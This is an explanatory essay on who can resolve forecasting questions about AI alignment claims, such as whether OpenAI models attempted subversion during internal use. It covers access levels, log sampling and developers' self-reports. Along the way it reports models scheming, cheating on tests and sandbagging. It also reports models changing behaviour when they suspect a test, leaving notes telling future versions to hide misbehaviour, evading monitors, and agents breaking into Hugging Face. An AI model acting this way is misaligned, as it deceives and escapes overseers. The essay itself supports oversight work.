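# Who can resolve forecasting questions about AI alignment when the evidence is inside the developer

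## What a resolver is and why access to the developer matters

OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that four outside organisations would assess the safety of its AI models from inside the company. One of them is Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Apollo's brief consists of four claims, which Mowshowitz (2026) quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. One is that OpenAI's models "have not attempted subversion during internal use".

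"Subversion" here means, as in Apollo's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), a model's attempts to undermine the mechanisms that align and control it or its successors. Switching off the software that monitors it would count, as would tampering with the training of the next version. "Internal use" covers the work that OpenAI's staff and automated systems do with the models, often before the public can try them.

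Somebody at OpenAI could perhaps say whether the claim is true. A journalist, a professor or a rival company could not, because any such attempt would have taken place on OpenAI's computers, and the record would be there too. This is awkward for anyone who wants to forecast how AI will turn out, because many of the statements forecasters most want to put probabilities on are alignment claims: statements about whether a model pursues the aims its developer intended, or whether some method makes it do so. A forecast on such a claim means little until a person or body, called the resolver, declares the answer.

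### How a forecasting question works

Someone could turn Apollo's claim into the question "Will any OpenAI model attempt subversion during internal use in the first half of 2027?" To post it on Metaculus, a site that scores the forecasts of thousands of people, they would have to supply resolution criteria, the written conditions under which the question resolves YES or NO. Metaculus compares these criteria to a legal contract because they fix both what people are predicting and how the site will score them. Background text on the page isn't binding in this way. The writer also sets a closing date, after which nobody can forecast, and a resolution date, when the answer should be known. The closing date must be at least an hour before the resolution date and can be much earlier.

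Only administrators can resolve questions on Metaculus, and they resolve most of them by looking up a source, such as a government statistic. For questions it thinks may be in the top one per cent for impact, Metaculus sometimes appoints a Resolution Council, an individual or group whose judgement settles the question. A question's criteria can also specify that it is about what a source publishes, in which case it resolves by the published statement even if that statement is wrong.

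Some questions never get an answer. Metaculus resolves a question as Ambiguous when the facts remain too uncertain, for instance because the available material doesn't cover the point, and annuls one when the facts are clear but an assumption in the wording has failed. Neither outcome affects anyone's score, and both can be called "annulment" for convenience.

Forecasters' scores depend on the resolver's decision. In an example on the site, a question stays open for five days and resolves YES. Alex, who forecast 80% throughout, earns 70 points against a fixed baseline. Bailey, who forecast 60% and withdrew after three days, earns 15. Cedar, who forecast 20% from the second day on, loses points. If the resolver had declared NO, the same forecasts would have lost points for Alex and gained points for Cedar.

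Metaculus designs its scores to be "proper", which means that forecasters do best, on average, by giving the probability they believe. The trouble is that the score rewards them for predicting the resolution, and the resolution may differ from the event. Let *p* be the chance that a model attempts subversion, *d* the chance that the resolver finds and announces an attempt that happened, and *f* the chance that the resolver announces one that did not happen. If the question resolves NO whenever the resolver announces nothing, the best forecast is

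*p* × *d* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose a forecaster puts *p* at 30%, thinks the resolver would catch four attempts in ten, and expects no false alarms. The best forecast is then 12%. A reader who took that figure for the chance that the models misbehave would underrate it by more than half. (The numbers are only an illustration. Nobody knows *d* for any real resolver of such a question.)

Annulling the question when the resolver finds nothing does not help, because the question would then count only if it resolved YES. The best forecast would be near 100% whatever the forecaster thought of the models. Metaculus warns against questions like this, which have no clear way to resolve NO. A useful forecast on the subversion question therefore needs a resolver with a high *d*, which depends mostly on what the resolver can examine.

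### Why the public record is not enough

By contrast, any reader can check the answer to a question about a benchmark, a standard set of test problems for AI models, if it is worded like this: "Will any model score above 90% on this benchmark by 30 June 2027, according to the table its maintainers publish?" Some test results also depend on how the testers count cheating. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, caught OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol cheating in its tests. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. The result depends on how such attempts are counted, so a question about it has to name the counting rule for people who disagree about AI to agree on the answer.

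Careful wording can't make the subversion question resolvable by outsiders. A reader could test the public version of a model for months and learn little about what an unreleased one did inside OpenAI the previous winter. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo writes that until recently outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release, while some of the most severe risks may arise in internal use long before that. Apollo also lists evaluation awareness as a limit of late testing, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it.

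Good behaviour in public is also weak evidence because a scheming model can hide its misconduct. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) compares such a model to a stock trader who breaks the law for profit and, if he covers his tracks well, looks just like an honest trader from outside.

Developers publish a good deal about their models. But *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that public information rarely gives a test's precise conditions or lets a reader tell whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. Much of the testing still happens in-house, according to Kumari's survey of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

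Leaks provide some of the missing evidence. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models Are Too...* reports that the news site Axios cited more than two dozen sources for a story that some internal models had concealed how they reach their answers or had given human monitors misleading explanations. The story may well be true, but a resolver could not settle a question about one company and one six-month period on the word of unnamed staff.

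### What the company holds

Three kinds of private evidence matter most: the model's weights, its training data and the logs of its use.

**Weights** are the numbers, often many billions of them, that a model acquires in training and that determine how it turns an input into an output. Someone who has them can run the model on any input without the public product's filters, and can study the activity inside it as it runs. Goodfire, another of OpenAI's four assessors, specialises in studying this activity, a field called interpretability. Developers also save checkpoints, copies of the model from particular moments in its training, which an investigator can compare to find out roughly when a behaviour appeared. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that surveys AI companies on safety, that outside assessors had received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the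 versions it was considering for launch. An investigator can use the weights to learn what a model tends to do, but not what it did for an OpenAI engineer in March, because weights don't include a record of the model's past use.

**Training data** is the material the model learned from. For recent models, that includes the tasks they practised on and the rewards they received. An investigator can use it to check whether training rewarded the model for behaving badly, and to judge a good test result. TecnoAndroid's *OpenAI accoglie sei valutatori di Apollo Research* relays an example from John Steidley, chief of staff at the research group Palisade Research, that an outsider needs such material to tell whether a developer trained a model to do well on a test of resistance to being shut down. Companies guard this material closely. OpenAI disclosed nothing when asked for the main public datasets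 behind its model, and Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* scored it zero on that item.

Training records can reveal alarming behaviour. OpenAI has published findings that GPT-5.6 Sol, while in training, began leaving instructions for its future versions to hide errors and misaligned behaviour from users, as UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* also reports. Outsiders know about this because OpenAI chose to tell them. This behaviour would not settle the subversion question, because it happened in training and the question asks about internal use.

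**Internal logs**, the records a company's systems keep while a model works, bear directly on that question. They contain the instructions the model received, its chain of thought (the reasoning text it writes before acting), the commands it ran, and the alerts it set off in monitoring software. A resolver who found a model disabling its monitor in the logs could resolve the question YES immediately. Resolving NO is much harder, because the resolver must be confident that the logs cover all internal use and that somebody has searched them properly. A gap in the records looks the same as good behaviour. Searching the logs is also difficult. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and investigators afterwards used other AI agents to look for harmful actions in the records. Chen, Rabanser and colleagues, in *Emerging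 trends in AI agent evaluation*, note that the investigators acknowledged the limits and biases of this approach.

Companies have sound reasons to keep model weights, training data and logs private. Someone who steals the weights gets the model without paying to train it, and can remove its safeguards and use it for crime. Rivals could learn a company's methods from its training data. Logs can contain customers' private information, unreleased code, or working instructions for an attack that a model discovered. Brundage and colleagues accept that many such details are confidential for good reason, and add that outsiders would need expert help to interpret them anyway. They also point out that companies already show sensitive information to financial auditors, possible buyers and hired security testers, on controlled terms. The need for confidentiality therefore explains why the public can't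 see this information, but it is a poor explanation for denying access to every outsider. Secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a company is protecting a trade secret or hiding a bad result.

### Three ways a resolver can fail

A resolver who cannot see the evidence has to rely on what the developer chooses to release. Administrators of forecasting sites are usually in this position. However careful and neutral they are, they will end up either annulling the question or resolving it NO because the developer has said nothing.

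Other resolvers *can see the evidence but may not be allowed to publish it*. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, and a wide range of non-public information. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. Apollo works under a similar restriction at OpenAI, which may ask it to remove confidential evidence from its reports, though not merely because a finding is unfavourable. A resolver in this position may be able to announce a verdict but not show the evidence for it. Whether that is enough depends on the resolution criteria, and a question writer who has not considered this may not discover the problem until the question is due to resolve.

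The last failure is a *stake in the answer*. A resolver has a conflict of interest when it gains or loses according to which answer it gives, whether or not the answer is right. OpenAI has such a stake in the subversion question. California sued the company in November 2026, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. A YES from OpenAI could help the state in court. A resolver with a conflict of interest may still be honest, but its convenient answers deserve less trust than the same answers from someone without a stake, and its inconvenient ones deserve more. An outside assessor may also have a stake if it depends on the company for fees or for its next invitation, which is why Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose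 financial ties and to wait out a period before moving between industry and audit jobs.

Asking about each failure separately is useful because the remedies differ and can conflict. The people best placed to read the logs usually rely on the company for access and for permission to speak.

### Who could resolve the question

A developer can answer a forecasting question through its own publications, such as the system card, a document that reports a new model's tests and safety findings. Outside evaluators, such as METR, test models or review a developer's reports without being based at the company. Embedded evaluators, like Apollo's team at OpenAI, work inside the company with access meant to approach an employee's. Government bodies include regulators and specialist testing institutes, such as the American and British ones that OpenAI listed as outside testers in 2025. Auditors, in the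 sense Brundage and colleagues propose, would verify a developer's safety and security claims using deep and secure access to nonpublic information.

It is safer for a question writer to start with the claim and the evidence that would settle it. The writer can then ask which candidates could see that evidence, publish a finding on it, and do so without a stake in the result. The criteria come last, and they need to name the resolver and say what happens if it reports nothing. Writers who start by picking the resolver that seems most trustworthy tend to trim the claim to fit what that resolver can see, so a question about subversion becomes a question about a test score.

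## Working out what evidence would settle the claim

Apollo's four claims concern the same models at the same company, but the evidence for them is in different places, and an outsider can partly check one of them today. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to verify or falsify a developer's safety claims. A question writer can do the same after settling a claim's wording, because small changes in wording change what would count as evidence.

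The wording of these four has already shifted. In October 2026 Apollo Research wrote that subversive reasoning "would be detected". In November OpenAI wrote "detectable", in the text that Mowshowitz quotes. If a monitor could have caught some reasoning but was switched off, that reasoning was detectable but not detected. Apollo also wanted strong tests to "suggest that the model does not have a propensity for subversion", whereas OpenAI wrote only that they "do not elicit subversion". Apollo's wording makes a claim about the model, with the tests as evidence, while OpenAI's covers only the results of certain tests.

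### Evidence for each claim

**The training claim** is that training did not incentivize subversion. In the later stages of training, developers show a model example answers, then use reinforcement learning, which means setting it tasks and rewarding it for success. Suppose a coding task gives full marks whenever the tests pass, and the model discovers that it can get full marks by switching off the program that checks its work. The training has then rewarded subversion, even if the engineers didn't intend it. The evidence would be in the rollouts, which are records of the model's attempts at its tasks, and in the rewards it got for them.

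Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) recommends testing checkpoints, inspecting the training data, and reviewing the decisions engineers made during the run. Those decisions matter because, for example, a team that finds alarming passages in a model's chain of thought may respond by adding examples of nicer-looking reasoning to the training data. Apollo argues that doing this often enough becomes hard to distinguish from training directly against the chain of thought. The reasoning would then look clean but would not be good evidence of anything.

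Tests on the finished model miss some of the evidence. In Apollo Research's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming*, the released version of Anthropic's Opus 4 schemed half as often as an early checkpoint when the testers gave them no goal and no nudge towards one. When the testers nudged them strongly, the two versions did not differ significantly. Someone with only the released model would not have seen the early checkpoint's higher rate.

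A resolver also has to decide how much incentive would make the claim false. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) mentions earlier joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured a grader's preferences over users' instructions during reinforcement learning. That falls short of subversion, but it is a pressure in a worrying direction. One faulty task among hundreds would be a different problem. The resolution criteria need to state whether either case is enough to make the claim false.

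**The testing claim** is that strong evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, do not elicit subversion. To check it, a resolver needs the prompts, settings and transcripts of every test, including the ones the developer abandoned. Outsiders can test the public version, and one confirmed attempt at subversion would refute the claim for that version. If they find none, the resolver still has to judge whether the tests were strong enough to support the claim. Published assessments are often comparisons, which can show that a model attempts subversion less than its predecessor but not that it never does. For example, the summary in Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes a comparison of GPT-5.6 Sol with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints.

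Settling the internal-use claim from the previous section requires the logs and a list of every system on which the models ran. OpenAI's published list of what Apollo will get in the first stage of its work includes "monitoring systems and flagged behaviors". Flagged behaviours are the ones the monitors caught, so somebody also has to read unflagged logs to estimate what the monitors missed.

Employees also have evidence, since an engineer may mention an odd incident to a colleague long before anyone files a report. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complains in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of OpenAI's assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

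**The detectability claim**, that the reasoning behind subversion would be detectable, can't be settled from logs alone because subversion may never have happened. The obvious test is to plant attempts at subversion and count how many the monitors catch, but the result is informative only if the planted attempts resemble real ones. A resolver would also have to check that the written chain of thought reflects the reasoning that drives the model's actions. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) separates the claims that monitors cover all internal use, that they would detect a model running out of control, and that they are trusted. The last claim is a concern because developers often build monitors from their own internal models.

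| Claim | Evidence needed | Who holds it | What query access alone could show | What it could not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training did not incentivize subversion | Checkpoints, example answers, tasks, rewards, rollouts, and a record of changes made during the run | The developer | That the released model misbehaves, which is a reason to suspect its training | What the training rewarded, or how earlier checkpoints behaved |
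| Strong evaluations and red teaming do not elicit subversion | Prompts, settings and transcripts of all tests, including those on unreleased versions | The developer and its invited testers; anyone, for their own tests on the public version | That some test elicits subversion from the public version | That no stronger test would, or anything about unreleased versions |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Logs of all internal use, a list of the systems involved, monitor alerts, staff accounts | The developer and its employees; occasionally an outside victim | Nothing directly | Whether an attempt took place |
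| Reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Raw chain of thought, activity inside the model, results on planted attempts, a map of which systems have monitors | The developer | Whether visible reasoning gives away misconduct in tests the outsider designs | Whether the company's own monitors would catch it |

### Access levels and the EU Code of Practice

A question that specifies "deep access" for its resolver is vague, because "access" covers many different things. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, January 2026) divides it into model access, model information and the evaluation time frame. Model access ranges from black-box to white-box. With black-box access, an evaluator can send prompts and read outputs. Grey-box access adds limited views of the internals and the ability to adjust the model with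 custom data, and white-box access lets the evaluator examine and change everything inside. Model information covers training data, the set-up in which the model will run, the developer's own test results, and its safeguards.

They combine these into three access levels, AL1 to AL3. Each level includes everything in the one below it.

| Level | Model access | Information | Time | Standard in the EU Code |
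|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, checkpoints, a version without safety training, chain of thought, safety filters on or off | Topics included in and excluded from training, system prompt, assertions about in-house tests, how the safeguards work and perform | At least 20 business days | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Further training on the evaluator's data, control over how the model picks words, the probability of each word | Tools and settings in deployment, a detailed description of in-house test methods | At least 20 business days | "State of the art" |
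| AL3 | All internal activity and training signals, further training with a custom objective, direct inspection of safety filters | Detailed breakdown of training data, full in-house test reports and transcripts, internal access rules | More than 20 business days | "More innovative" |

The last column refers to the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which sets out how companies that sign it will meet their duties under the AI Act. The Code requires signatories to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access and names three standards that could meet the requirement, but it doesn't list what each contains. Charnock and colleagues matched the levels to the standards themselves, and they acknowledge that the Code is open to interpretation and that they used only public information. They interpret AL1 as the minimum the Code requires of signatories.

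Companies have often given outside evaluators less access than this. Apollo and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the paper came out, outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box methods on any closed model. That is beginning to change, as Goodfire is due to analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

Charnock and colleagues designed the levels for dangerous capabilities, meaning what a model could do if somebody asked it to. Alignment claims are about what a model tends to do, or did. The AL3 list has transcripts of in-house tests but no logs of internal use and no reinforcement learning rollouts. An evaluator with full AL3 access could examine the testing claim closely and make some headway on the training claim, and would still have no idea whether a model had tampered with a monitor in March. Criteria that depend on access should therefore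 name the records the resolver must see. (The levels are also easy to confuse with AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits.)

### Why good behaviour in tests is weak evidence

Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that governments have started asking for proof that behavioural tests cannot supply. Many recent laws and guidelines call for reviewable evidence that, for example, a model has no hidden objectives. Tests record only behaviour, so a model that hides an objective during testing leaves the same record as a model that never had one.

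Seth and Sankarapu use the term "audit gap" for the difference between the access a rule assumes and the access independent verifiers can get. They looked for it in 21 laws, guidelines and similar instruments from around the world, and studied seven of them closely. In each of the seven, verifiers lacked the access the rule assumed for at least one of its claims. California's SB-53 got the worst rating. The ratings involve judgement, particularly about what access counts as normal, but the overall result held when they recoded the disputed cases. They think testing is sufficient for showing that a capability is present, or for putting limits on bias.

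The value of a clean test result depends on how often subversive models recognise tests and behave well during them, a problem called evaluation awareness. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance that a model would subvert its developer at 30%, and the tests never accuse an innocent model. If the tests would expose nine in ten subversive models, a clean result should lower the forecast to about 4%. If they would expose half, the forecast should fall only to about 18%. If a subversive model would recognise every test and behave well, the forecast should stay at 30%.

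Several experiments have measured how a model's belief that it is being tested affects its behavior. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) reports a project with OpenAI in which researchers edited the o3 model's reasoning. When they removed passages in which o3 speculated that it was in a test, its rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Apollo Research also describes a case in which o3 graded a transcript of its own deliberate underperformance after being told that admitting it would stop its deployment. Sometimes o3 answered honestly only because it had worked out that the situation was a test.

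Reading the chain of thought catches some evaluation awareness but probably not most of it. Anthropic found signs of unspoken evaluation awareness in the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model 6.5% of the time, compared with 0.8% for awareness the model put into words. Another Anthropic method found signs of unspoken awareness 16% of the time.

Apollo concludes that evaluators need the model's raw chain of thought, versions of the model with fewer safeguards, the ability to train it further, and its activations (its internal states while producing an answer). It also asks for any tool the developer uses to suppress evaluation awareness in its own tests. This goes beyond AL2, which doesn't include activations. Apollo would benefit from such access because it earns its income from evaluations. The figures from the OpenAI and Anthropic experiments are harder to discount, because they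 made those companies' own models look worse.

Tests can also overstate misbehavior. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models prone to "metagaming" (reasoning about the test itself) respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, which OpenAI found surprising. Models that scored better in the test still tended to do better in real use, so the test was useful for ranking them. Outsiders can't check the real-use data, but if the finding holds up, test results are better evidence for a question about which of two models misbehaves less than for a question about how often either one does.

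White-box access won't settle everything either. Seth and Sankarapu cite a study in which simple classifiers applied to a model's internal activity caught 95% to 99% of deceptive answers with a false alarm rate of 1%. They also cite a contest in which teams with interpretability tools did better at uncovering a planted objective than a team without access to the data. In both cases the researchers knew the right answer because they had set up the deception or planted the objective themselves, and nobody knows the answer in advance for a new model. Seth and Sankarapu accept that interpretability is not yet mature enough to rule out a hidden objective on its own.

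### What outsiders can settle with public models

Many useful alignment questions can be resolved without evidence from inside the developer. CheatBench, a benchmark from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, measures how often models take illegitimate shortcuts, such as looking up a hidden answer key. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’* reported cheat probabilities of 11% for Claude Opus 5.5, 39% for Muse Spark 1.3, and 78% for Grok. A question about next year's figures could be resolved from the published table. Rival developers can also test each other's models. OpenAI reported that in the summer of 2025 it and Anthropic each ran their in-house misalignment tests on the other's public models and published the results.

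A model that a company serves over the internet is hard to test because the company can update or withdraw it, its filters may block the test, and usage limits may keep the sample too small. A question should specify the model version and how the question resolves if that version becomes unavailable before anyone tests it.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, avoid these problems. Their weights stay fixed, and any researcher can have white-box access. That makes them suitable for questions about methods, such as "Will a published training technique at least halve the rate of covert actions in this named model, on this named test?" Two teams who disagree can rerun the experiment. The results may not carry over to a larger closed model, and researchers can't tell from the weights alone what the developer's training rewarded, so they would also need the developer to publish its training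 records. Absence claims still can't be settled, because researchers don't yet know what to look for.

In short, outsiders can settle that a behaviour exists, how often it appears under a fixed procedure, and whether a method changes it.

### How many clean logs would be enough

Suppose a resolver does get into the company and can read some of the logs, but not all of them. It reads *n* logs, chosen at random, and finds no subversion. If attempts occur in a share *r* of all logs, the chance of a clean sample is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. Setting that to 5% and solving for a small *r* gives

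*r* ≈ 3 / *n*

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. This is the 95% upper bound: if the true rate were any higher, a sample this clean would turn up less than one time in twenty. A thousand clean logs put the bound at 0.3%, or three in every thousand. To rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, the resolver needs about 300,000 clean logs.

All this assumes that the resolver recognises every attempt. With hundreds of thousands of logs, software will do most of the reading. If it catches a share *s* of attempts, the number of logs needed becomes 3 / (*r* × *s*), so a monitor that catches half of attempts doubles the number to 600,000. People would also have to check each false alarm. At the 1% rate in the deception study, 300,000 logs containing no attempts would produce 3,000 false alarms.

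Anthropic's review of its cybersecurity tests suggests how rare such events can be. The company went through more than 141,000 runs and found three cases in which models had reached real systems, according to SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*. That is roughly 1 in 47,000. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have missed all three cases about 98% of the time. For a 95% chance of including even one, Anthropic would have needed to sample about 89,000 runs, nearly two thirds of the total. (These were security tests, so the rate can't be carried over to ordinary internal work.)

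An upper bound on the rate of attempts also doesn't establish Apollo's claim that models *have not attempted* subversion. If a company's agents ran ten million sessions in six months, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would still mean 100 attempts. A question writer can avoid this problem by asking whether the rate is below a stated figure. A question about whether any attempt occurred needs a resolver who can search every session with a monitor that misses almost nothing.

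The arithmetic holds only for a random sample, in which every log had a known chance of selection. If the developer picks the logs, it can leave out the bad ones, and *n* then measures little more than the developer's effort. Even an honest developer might pick the logs that are easiest to export. If those all came from office assistants, 300,000 of them would provide no evidence about a research agent with permission to edit the monitoring code. A resolver may take more logs from risky systems, as long as it records each log's chance of selection and corrects for it afterwards.

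Logged actions also come in related groups. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 agent actions from the single break-in of July 2026. A resolver that treated each action as independent would greatly overestimate its evidence, so it should sample whole sessions, or whole groups of agents that were working together.

The monitor's misses may not be random either. A monitor that catches half the attempts testers plant may catch none of those made by a model that has learned to avoid it. Mantas Mazeika, who worked on CheatBench, told IT Brew that training might inadvertently teach models to cover their tracks. In that case, *s* is close to zero for the attempts that matter most, and collecting more clean logs doesn't make up for it.

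### Checking private evidence without releasing it

Outsiders have several ways to run checks on records that they are not allowed to read.

The simplest way to test data that stays inside the developer is to have the developer run the evaluator's test. Apollo has proposed this for training records. The evaluator writes grading prompts that instruct an AI model to look for, say, signs that the model under test was gaming its training, and the developer runs them and reports the scores. The same approach would work on logs of internal use. However, the developer could change the prompts, leave out files or misreport the scores. The evaluator also has trouble improving its prompts without seeing raw examples, so Apollo suggests that the developer return only a small selection, such as the highest-scoring examples or those on which different graders disagree most.

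A **secure enclave** deals with some of the distrust. It is a sealed part of a computer whose contents the machine's owner can't normally read, and it can produce a signed statement of which program ran inside. The developer puts in the logs, the evaluator puts in its classifier, and only the agreed result comes out. The evaluator's test also stays secret, so the developer can't train a model to pass it. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne argued in a 2025 position paper that privacy has to be mutual in this way. Charnock and colleagues, citing that paper and a 2024 work on enclaves by Trask and colleagues, note that all the parties still have to be online at the same time.

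A **zero-knowledge proof** lets a developer prove that a stated computation on secret data gave a stated result, without revealing the data. It relies on mathematics rather than trusted hardware. In principle, OpenAI could prove that an agreed classifier had run on a particular set of logs and flagged none of them. Charnock and colleagues cite 2024 papers by Waiwitlikhit and colleagues and by South and colleagues, and think such privacy tools must become more efficient on large computations before anyone can rely on them at scale. Running a large AI monitor over 300,000 logs is a very large computation.

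Both methods need a fixed set of logs, which a developer can establish with a **hash**, a short string of characters computed from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a different string. If a developer publishes a hash of its logs every night, it can't edit them later without detection, because the edited files would no longer match. Hashes also make honest random sampling possible, because the developer can commit to a numbered list of logs before someone outside the company draws the numbers.

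None of these methods proves that the logs are complete. A hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the developer computed the hash, but the file may already have had a gap in it. An enclave processes only what the developer loads, and a zero-knowledge proof covers only the logs the developer committed to. If an agent ran on a machine that kept no logs, or deleted its record before the nightly hash, all these checks would still pass. Missing logs are a greater danger than usual for this claim, because a model that subverts its monitoring may leave no record of having done so.

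Evidence about whether the logs are complete has to come from outside the logging system. A resolver could compare the logs with records that the company keeps for other reasons, such as the computing time each team used, the traffic leaving its network or its cloud bills. If the agents used a million hours of computing time and the logs cover 900,000, the resolver knows that 100,000 hours are missing. These are company records too, but a developer would have to falsify several unrelated systems consistently to hide the gap. An outside victim's records can also help, as Hugging Face's did. A question writer can require the resolver to report what share of internal computing time the logs cover, and can set a minimum share below which a finding of "no attempts" doesn't count as a NO.

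## Relying on the developer's own report

The quickest way to settle Apollo's subversion claim would be to ask OpenAI, which already has the logs and staff who understand them and needs nobody's permission to read them. A question writer can draw on that access by tying the question's resolution to a document the company will publish anyway, such as a system card or a risk report (a developer's written argument about how much risk its models pose).

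Developers can publish facts that no outsider could compile. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* lists some that Anthropic released in September 2026. In August, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. A monitor checked each action before it ran and blocked about 0.002% of more than a billion decisions, or some 20,000. A second system read transcripts afterwards, flagged about 100,000 a week for another automated check, and passed about 50 of the most serious to people. These figures are much more direct evidence about internal use than any test of a public model could be.

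Developers also publish at a predictable time. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, requires a large developer to publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results by the day it deploys a new frontier model. The summary can be part of the system card. A forecasting question that relies on this summary will therefore usually have a published source to resolve it.

### What a false statement could cost

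SB 53 also penalizes developers for lying about risk. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* forbids a frontier developer from making "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own safety frameworks. Those frameworks must cover the risk of a model getting around its overseers during internal use, so a false claim that no model had attempted subversion could plausibly break the law.

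The ban has a wide exception, though, for statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. If OpenAI's monitors had missed several attempts, OpenAI could announce that it had found none, probably without breaking the law. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* caps the penalty at $1 million per violation, and only the state's attorney general can sue. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the good-faith exception among the changes that narrowed the bill, along with a cut in the maximum penalty from $10 million. Another change took risk assessments of internal use out of the public reports. Large developers instead send confidential summaries of them to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets. A forecasting site therefore can't cite the documents most relevant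 to the subversion question.

A developer may care more about its reputation than about the fine. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) argue in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because their publications leave a written record that regulators and others can use if a safety claim turns out to be wrong. This argument is persuasive about outright lies, which an engineer with access to the logs could expose, but less persuasive about the many ways a developer can be selective while making accurate statements.

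### Choosing the measure

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index is an example of a measure that the developer controls at every step. It estimates how much of Anthropic's AI research and development is done by Claude, the company's AI model. The index is one of the metrics in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which the company presents as a way to let the public see how fast AI is developing. The scale, devised by the research group Epoch AI, runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At AL4 the AI "leads", which means it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26% of the work at AL4 in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, and none at AL5.

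Anthropic built the measurement from Slack messages and other internal records, and used its own models to do the rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges that the industry has no standard method and that AI systems may be poor judges of AI-generated work. More than 90% of the work was rated AL3 or AL4. At AL3, the AI performs large portions of a task under close human direction. A slightly more generous rater could move a lot of work from AL3 to AL4, and replacing the rater with a newer model could change the index even if the work stayed the same. Outsiders can't check the ratings because the records are private.

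Anthropic's preferred answer is also unclear. A high figure might impress investors, and ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) notes that the company is preparing to list its shares. A high figure also supports the case that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has made for slowing the industry down, but it might alarm regulators. A resolver has to know the direction of a bias to correct for it, and for this index a reasonable person could argue either way.

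The oversight figures also depend on what is counted. The monitor's 100% coverage applies only to agents on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, so an unmonitored agent running elsewhere would not lower it. Anthropic also reported that safety work received about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development, or about 12% of the part that went to AI-driven research. Those figures come from a single week in July. Anthropic calls them conservative, and they may be, but a company could choose a week in which safety work received an unusually large share.

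OpenAI judged its own progress more openly. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), it announced that, by its own measurements, it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that, under human direction, does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reported that over half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to step in. Both statements can be true, because OpenAI's definition allows for human direction. A reader who expects an intern to work unsupervised for a few days would say that OpenAI had not reached its goal. OpenAI's next goal is an AI researcher by March 2028, and it claims "strong progress" towards it, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed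 up its own development?*. OpenAI will presumably judge whether it has met that goal too.

### Choosing the threshold

A developer that sets its own threshold has a further advantage, because crossing it usually costs money. Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research is reached when AI speeds up the work enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* explains that by then the company plans to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens inside its own AI development. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its August 2026 risk report, said AI had made its research significantly faster but that it did not believe the work was going twice as fast as it would without AI. Anthropic therefore had not found the sustained twofold acceleration that would cross its threshold.

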